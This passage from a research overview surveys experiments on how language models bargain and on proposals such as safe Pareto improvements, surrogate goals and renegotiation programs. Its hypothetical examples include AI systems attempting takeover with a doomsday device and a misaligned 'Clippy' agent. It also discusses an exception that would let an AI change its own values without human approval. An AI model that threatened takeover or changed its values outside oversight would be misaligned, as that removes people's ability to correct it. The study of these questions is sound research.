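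Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate traits. The results for the sixteen models partly support this, since their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% while their average demands varied by only 19 percentage points. But none of the models that cooperated about 70% of the time were in these pairings. There is also some evidence that the two traits are connected. Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demanded only 32–41% in the Nash demand game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Overall, how a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to be a fairly weak predictor of what it will demand.

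The models' demands are some of the best evidence for convergence. Almost any two averages in this range add up to less than 100, even though nobody gave the models a common fairness standard. In a symmetric game with 100 tokens, 50 is an obvious limit, and the models mostly stayed at or below it.

However, pairs of models with the same average demand can clash at different rates. Two models that always demand 45 never clash, while two that each demand 30 half the time and 60 the other half clash in a quarter of their games. The averages also combine first demands with demands made after nine rounds of experience, although the first demand matters most in a bargain that happens only once.

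Other agents can also exploit low demands. Two models that each ask for 32 tokens leave 36 unclaimed. An agent that expects the other to ask for 32 does best to ask for 68, and this is safer the more reliably the other makes that low demand. The same is true in Chicken, where 20 of the 25 models drove straight, the risky option, in fewer than 9% of rounds. Models that nearly always swerve rarely crash into each other, but a more aggressive model can gain by driving straight against them. The results are therefore peaceful partly because nobody had trained a model to exploit the others.

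### Cooperation that stops in the last round

The ten-round cooperation games also test how well past behaviour predicts a final, decisive choice. The models played a known number of rounds, so they could defect in the tenth with no prospect of punishment.

| Model | Cooperation overall | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0% |
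| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about equally often over the first nine rounds. In the tenth, Gemini 3 Pro always defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often as before.

This supports DiGiovanni's warning that different predictions can fit the same record. It is also relevant to his suggestion that a system might carry fair habits from situations where others can respond to its policy into situations where they can't. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done something like that, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Affonso thinks Anthropic's training may have led its models to value cooperation for its own sake, though he acknowledges that they may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

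### Haggling over a price

In ordinary negotiations, two sides that open with high demands can still reach a deal by lowering them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models negotiate the price of an item 15,000 times. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model. Each side had a private limit (the most the buyer should pay or the least the seller should accept), and the two could exchange messages and formal offers over several rounds.

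One model opened with aggressive offers and then made measured concessions. It captured the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures. With only five models, it is hard to separate the effect of negotiating style from that of general competence, but aggressive opening demands did not prevent deals here.

If a developer selects models that do well in this kind of tournament, the models might learn to ask for a lot and concede later. If such a model then had to submit one binding demand, its usual opening offer could cause the conflict that its later concessions would normally prevent.

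Bergemann and colleagues also found that frontier models sometimes accepted prices beyond their own limits. In those cases the model's demand was not firm, since its counterpart could talk it into settling for less. Such a model is easier to exploit but less likely to end up in conflict.

Training can change how hard a model bargains. The researchers trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then had the models practise against a single frontier model, using reinforcement learning to reward good results. This restored the lost deals but reversed some of the improvement in the terms. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly refusing a deal and accepting a bad one. A developer who used a different reward could presumably produce a much more stubborn negotiator.

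### When models know each other's values

Private information is one reason bargaining fails, so giving both sides the facts might help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, usually pairing copies of the same model. Each model was told to maximise its own gains.

In one test, a buyer and a seller exchanged up to six messages about a price, and the last message could only accept or reject an offer. Under "coarse" information, the two sides knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. Under "full" information, they knew exactly what the item was worth to the buyer and what it cost the seller. The researchers gave a score of 1 to an even division of the gains and 0 to a failure to agree. For a deal in which the seller receives a share $x$ of the gains, the score is

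$$4x(1-x)$$

Full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57. A pair would score 0.17 if every deal gave one side about 96% of the gains. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains evenly with the same information. The test used only fifteen combinations of cost and value, but the differences between models are large.

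Knowing the facts did not give the models the same idea of a reasonable deal. A negotiator who knows the other side's limit can use it to find a fair price or the worst price the other side might still accept.

In a second test, the two sides exchanged goods instead of agreeing on a price. The first agent had more opportunity to gain at the expense of the total in a third of these markets, the second agent did in another third, and the two had equal opportunities in the rest. Full information reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Gemini 3.7 Flash benefited from full information only in the markets with equal opportunities. This is weak evidence that unequal positions make agreement harder, as the theory of rival fairness standards would suggest.

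The losses were larger when agents could not revise their demands. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted one price at the same time as the others. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, stopping when a bid was below the asking price.

Knowing each other's valuations could prevent a buyer and seller from reaching a deal. Suppose both know that an item is worth 80 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. If the seller asks for 70 and the buyer offers 50, each is trying to keep 30 of a gain of 40, and there is no sale. In the experiment, agents with coarse information knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. When agents had exact figures instead, total gains fell from 97.4% of the maximum to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from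 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains evenly when it could haggle but lost over a third of them in an auction where it had to name one final price. Someone who had seen only the haggling would have had little reason to expect this loss. The auction is closer than haggling to a commitment race, where neither side can respond to the other's demand before its own becomes final.

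### When each side thinks the other is bound

Cobben and colleagues came closer to testing commitments themselves. In some versions of the stories, they told six models that the other party had signed a binding contract to take a particular action. In Chicken, this action was usually to swerve. The contract raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, while a message that only announced the other party's intention raised it to 26%.

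Driving straight is the best response to someone who has to swerve, so each choice made sense given what the model had read. But both sides received the same assurance, and nothing forced either of them to swerve. The result resembles the earlier example in which two systems each expected the other to settle for 40 and both demanded 60. It shows how models react to another party's commitment, but not what would happen if they made enforceable commitments of their own. A real contract binding both drivers to swerve would have prevented every crash.

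Recommendations from a trusted mediator increased the share of cases with the best total payoff by 31 percentage points across all the games, compared with 3 points for contracts. The mediator privately told each side what to do. The researchers chose the recommendations by maximising the product of the two sides' gains, so the models did not have to settle on an outcome or a fairness standard. Developers with conflicting interests would first have to agree on a mediator and on what it should recommend.

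The open-source games described earlier, in which language-model agents wrote programs that could read each other, are a closer test of conditional commitments.

### From text games to high-stakes bargaining

The models in these experiments lose nothing when a deal fails. Cobben and colleagues' stories describe wars and disasters. To check whether models treated these stories as tests, the researchers had another model search 2,666 samples of reasoning, and it found signs of this in nine. But only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the ten models checked, and a model might treat a story as a test without writing that down. The models were also giving advice, and an AI system that controls resources might act differently.

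In an Anthropic experiment in December 2025, about seventy people let Claude agents make real trades for them (Erdogan et al.). The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. This shows that agents can complete ordinary trades, but when a failed deal costs so little, neither side has much reason to threaten the other or commit itself in advance.

Most of the games are also symmetric, which avoids most disputes about fairness. Cobben and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas. That is plausible for the temptation to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma but less so for bargaining, as the failures among Stastny and colleagues' small learning agents suggest. An equivalent test for language models would give two of them different but defensible standards of fairness, let them discuss the difference, and then make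 their final demands binding.

Behaviour can also change from one release of a model to the next. In Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation by OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation by Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Providers withdrew two of the models in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark before the researchers could repeat their tests. A developer who predicted the behaviour of a rival's system from its predecessor could easily be wrong about whether it would cooperate.

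These experiments are most useful for comparing conditions. When the same models behave differently because they can see exact values or cannot revise an offer, researchers have found a cause of failure that designers can look for in larger systems. The failure rates are much harder to apply to those systems. Even 300 games without a clash would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, which would hardly matter in a second-hand market but could matter a great deal if each failure were a war. The frontier models in Affonso's study played each combination of game and opponent only once.

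## Limiting the damage when demands stay incompatible

If capable systems do not reliably make compatible demands, it may still be possible to make the resulting conflicts less destructive. Several proposals are meant to do this without the parties first agreeing on what is fair.

### Offers that get worse for both sides

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* starts with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Alice thinks 12 each is fair, but Bob thinks he should get 13 and Alice 11. If Alice agreed to that, other agents would have a reason to adopt Bob's standard. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Bob. Bob then gets less than the 12 he would have had under her standard, so he gains nothing by disagreeing, and both still do better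 than 8.

Yudkowsky turns this into a procedure. Each party writes a list of outcomes, beginning with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for that party and slightly worse for the other. One of his lists begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the party's own payoff first. The parties move down their lists until they reach an outcome that is on both.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and each step takes 2 units from the party making it and 1 from the other. Alice thinks she should get 60, and Bob thinks they should get 50 each. Alice's list runs 60–40, 58–39, 56–38 and so on, while Bob's runs 50–50, 49–48, 48–46. After ten steps, both lists reach 40 for Alice and 30 for Bob. The table shows what happens if Alice demands other amounts and Bob still demands 50.

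| Alice's demand | Steps | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Each extra unit that Alice demands reduces her payoff by one unit and Bob's by two. She therefore can't gain by exaggerating, but an honest disagreement over 10 units wastes 30.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each party should get what the other thinks it deserves. Alice would then get 50 and Bob 40, which is better for both than 40 and 30. But demanding 60 instead of 50 would leave Bob with 10 less and Alice no worse off. Other commenters pointed out that she could use this to punish or blackmail him.

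Yudkowsky worried about lenient counterparts too. Suppose some agents demand only 40, the rest demand 50, and Alice can't tell them apart. If each step takes half as much from the other side as from the party making it, as in the table, Alice gains by demanding 60 only if more than half of the agents are lenient. If it takes a tenth as much from the other side, honest disagreement wastes much less, but she gains if more than a tenth are lenient. With no penalty, she gains if even one agent is lenient.

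All this assumes that both parties use the procedure. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, bargaining with an aligned one, Friendly. Clippy does not mind conflict much and is confident that Friendly will back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may demand more.

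For example, suppose Clippy demands 70 and is 90% sure that Friendly will settle for 30. Otherwise Friendly will demand 50, and they will fight and get nothing without the procedure. Staying out is worth 63 to Clippy on average. With the procedure, Clippy would get 30 from a clash instead of nothing, so taking part would be worth 66 if Friendly behaved the same way. But if taking part lowers the chance of Friendly settling for 30 below 82.5%, Clippy does better by staying out.

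Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which may be much harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two drivers in Chicken could agree to toss a coin for the right of way. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that neither will want to toss a coin if each expects the other to swerve. Even a driver who is less confident that the other will swerve has a reason to claim to be sure.

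A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute. It is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They asked whether people who delegate a game to representatives could improve their instructions without predicting how the representatives would play.

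Write $p$ for the parties' original strategies, $f(p)$ for the changed ones and $U_i$ for party $i$'s payoff. The change $f$ is a safe Pareto improvement if

$$U_i(f(p))\ge U_i(p)$$

for every party and every possible $p$, and at least one party does strictly better in at least one case.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, a version of Chicken, the second driver has an extra option, "Concede", which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose "Concede" alone, because swerving is always better for it. But the drivers can jointly commit to "Concede" and share the 8.

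They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and decide beforehand what each combination will lead to:

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs on the road | Payoffs on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff on paper is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The drivers therefore face the same choice as before on a different scale, and neither is worse off whatever they choose. If both write "dare", they still have to crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. If they ruled out crashes, daring would be safe and both would dare.

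The argument assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. The assumption is plausible for representatives who care only about payoffs, but less certain for language models, which cooperated far less in a Prisoner's Dilemma when researchers removed the story around it.

### A harmless target for threats

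A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others will threaten something harmless instead of something the person cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as equally bad, so she can threaten to do that instead.

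Suppose leaving the market costs Bob $300 and earns Alice $300, and the advertisements would cost Bob $500. His agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time.

| Alice's threat | If the agent gives in | If it refuses | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative advertisements | Alice +300, Bob −300 | Alice −100, Bob −500 | +140 | −380 |
| Burning $100 | Alice +300, Bob −300 | Alice −100, Bob 0 | +140 | −180 |

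Bob saves $200 on average and Alice loses nothing, but she also has no reason to prefer the new threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising, but this might backfire if Alice doesn't understand the surrogate goal and threatens to advertise anyway. Or the agent could respond the same way to a threat to burn only $90. Alice's average would rise to $144, so both would gain.

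Bob will be tempted to cheat by having his agent ignore the threat, since burning money does him no harm. But if Alice expects that, she will go back to threatening to run advertisements. The arrangement works only if she believes the agent will give in as often as before.

Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal takes nothing from Alice, so she has little reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed payment to leave him alone.

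### Keeping both demands but avoiding the worst conflict

A renegotiation program makes the same demand as before, but looks for a milder outcome if the demands are incompatible. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. The first demands 50% and the second 80%. If they can't agree, both try to take over, and the second also triggers a doomsday device.

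Each system could replace its program with one that works like this:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    follow the original program
else:
    work out what the two original programs would do
    if they would clash and both propose the same milder outcome:
        take the milder outcome
    else:
        do what the original program would do
```

Both systems might propose a takeover attempt without the doomsday device. If such an attempt is worth 10 to each on average and the device would leave each with −100, both gain 110 by leaving it out. Their demands are still 50% and 80%, so they still have not agreed on a division.

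*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether each party would choose such a program for itself. If the other side does not renegotiate, the new program acts like the one it replaces. If both sides renegotiate and propose the same improvement, both gain. So a party has nothing to lose by switching, as long as the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

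### No worse off than after giving in

The systems might still propose different milder outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues' main result is that, under certain assumptions, each party will get at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome that is worst for it, so no party ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

They illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting:

| Outcome | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
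|---|---|---|
| Meet in slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Meet in slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Meet in slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No meeting | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first assistant insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, so there is no meeting. The lowest payoff either person could get from an efficient outcome is 1. The result guarantees each person at least 1, which they can get by meeting in slot 3.

To reach it, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead of the failed meeting. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for one person and no worse for the other. The first program lists slots 1 and 3, and the second lists slots 2 and 3, so they meet in slot 3. If the second program had also listed slot 1, the rule would have picked slot 1, which is better for the first person and no worse for the second. The first program therefore loses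 nothing by adding slot 3.

The first program could lose by offering more. Suppose it also accepted a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each person. A second program that would have accepted slot 1 might now hold out for the coin toss. This is why the guarantee stops at slot 3, even though the coin toss would be better for both people than slot 3.

Each program must also be able to change its list in response to the other's. Otherwise, adding slot 3 could replace an outcome that the first person would have preferred, worth 1.5 to them and 0.5 to the second person.

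The result depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can read each other's programs exactly, and recognise the ones that renegotiate.
- They know each other's options and payoffs.
- They are certain that the other side will not respond worse to a program because it renegotiates or adds these fallback outcomes.
- If two programs look equally good, they choose the one that accepts more outcomes.
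- The rule for selecting from the overlap does not make anyone worse off when the parties add outcomes that are at least as good for both.

The assumption about fallback outcomes is the most doubtful. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the second party might gain by shortening its own list once it knows the first will add a fallback. The first party might fix this by adding the fallback only if the second does not shorten its list in response. One of the three researchers has called this fix promising but is not very confident that it works.

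The guarantee is also modest. If two systems can divide 100 units any way they like, each gets nothing in one of the efficient outcomes, so its guaranteed payoff is zero. That doesn't help if both would get zero without a deal anyway, but it matters a great deal if they would otherwise fight a war in which each loses 100 units.

### When safer conflict leads to higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement leaves neither party worse off for any given pair of demands, but the parties may choose different demands because they expect the improvement to protect them. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people take more risks because they have insurance.

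Suppose two systems in the earlier 40/60 game each see a 75% chance that the other will demand 40. If each would lose 100 in a conflict, demanding 60 is too risky, so both demand 40 and get it. If both expect a renegotiation program to replace the conflict with a harmless one, they both demand 60 and get nothing, which leaves them worse off than they would have been without the program.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to accept such an improvement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands. It tentatively offers two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence", a party makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under "foreknowledge independence", its demand also doesn't depend on whether it expects the counterpart to take part.

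The renegotiation programs above can meet the first condition, because anyone who reads them can see that they demand 50% and 80% in either case. The second condition is harder to check, because the second system's developer may have chosen 80% instead of 60% because it expected the other side to renegotiate, and the code wouldn't reveal this. Clippy had the same difficulty verifying what Friendly would otherwise have demanded.

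The order of decisions may matter for surrogate goals. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal and then chooses its demands has something to lose if others carry out threats against that goal. Someone without the surrogate goal who sets the demands first may be less cautious, since the threats would do them no harm.

### Choosing among improvements

A game may have many safe Pareto improvements, and each player may prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied how often improvements exist and how hard they are to choose between. They generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players write their choices on paper and pay each other made improvements much more common than under earlier methods, and larger on average. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose an improvement, because the players could use them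 to shift gains from one to the other.

In some games, payments between the players are not enough. In the drivers' game without the "Concede" option, for example, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, so there is nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor. The drivers write down their choices and agree never to crash. If both write "dare", they swerve and pay the investor 24 in total, which leaves each with −9, the same payoff as in a crash.

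The drivers sell an investor the right to this payment in advance and split the proceeds. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare in one game out of 36 on average, and the right is worth about 0.67. Selling it raises the drivers' average total from 5.33 to 6. They still face the same penalty when both dare, but the investor receives what a crash would have destroyed.

The investor must not be able to influence the drivers, and the drivers must be able to pay. The second condition could be hard to meet in the cases that matter most, because two governments or AI systems may be unable to make any payment that would hurt them as much as a catastrophic war.

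DiGiovanni and colleagues' result solves part of the selection problem. The parties can reach the guaranteed minimum without agreeing on a particular improvement, but they may still fail to agree on anything better.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat of the same cost, without otherwise changing the models' behaviour.

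They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the models were supposed to ignore, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

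The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate prompts to have the model decide whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrite it as an ordinary threat, then respond to the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

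A model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, which is the temptation Bob faced. The three-step method addresses this by using separate prompts, so the model sees only an ordinary threat when it decides how to respond.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing, over 10% if not |
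| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios without threats, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. In that scenario, a model with a badly implemented surrogate goal might go to great lengths to save the cash. The three-step method had the smallest side effects, because a model that detects no surrogate threat responds to the original text as usual.

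The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests.

These results are encouraging, but the models are old by 2026 standards, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones about as often as to real ones.

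The task was much simpler than a real negotiation because the models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. A real threatened party might respond by running its own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also did not test whether the party making threats would believe in the surrogate goal and direct its threats at that goal instead.

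### What developers could settle early

Developers may agree on such measures more easily than their future systems could, partly because they don't yet know which arrangement will favour them. Torges adds that people tend to fear a catastrophe more than they want a very large gain, and so may care more about avoiding conflict than getting the best deal. AI systems are less likely to have this bias.

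He also quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know exactly which efficient deals are available start manoeuvring for the one that suits them best. Those who don't know have to explore the possibilities together, and although they may miss some gains, they are less likely to end in a stalemate.

Developers probably couldn't agree on bargaining rules directly, because neural networks learn many of these rules only implicitly. They could instead agree on compatible rewards or training environments, or use the same bargaining component. They could also build one system together, which would remove the need for bargaining between their systems.

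Any of these arrangements might favour one developer over another, so the developers could also fail to agree. If they release new systems regularly, one may accept poor cooperation for a while in the hope of a better arrangement later. Torges thinks compatible behaviour could also emerge by trial and error, as developers fix early systems that deal badly with each other. This would require AI progress to be slow enough for developers to learn from minor failures.

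Safe Pareto improvements require less agreement, because developers can leave the division of resources open. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but worries that people or early systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

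An early commitment could also remove another party's incentive to cooperate. If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making demands, a system that has already locked in its demand may be too late to use them. But the Center warns that trying to keep options open could delay commitments that would have made these improvements possible.

The Center plans to test when current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to compile a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems. Its researchers have the impression, not based on systematic testing, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a good deal of background material.
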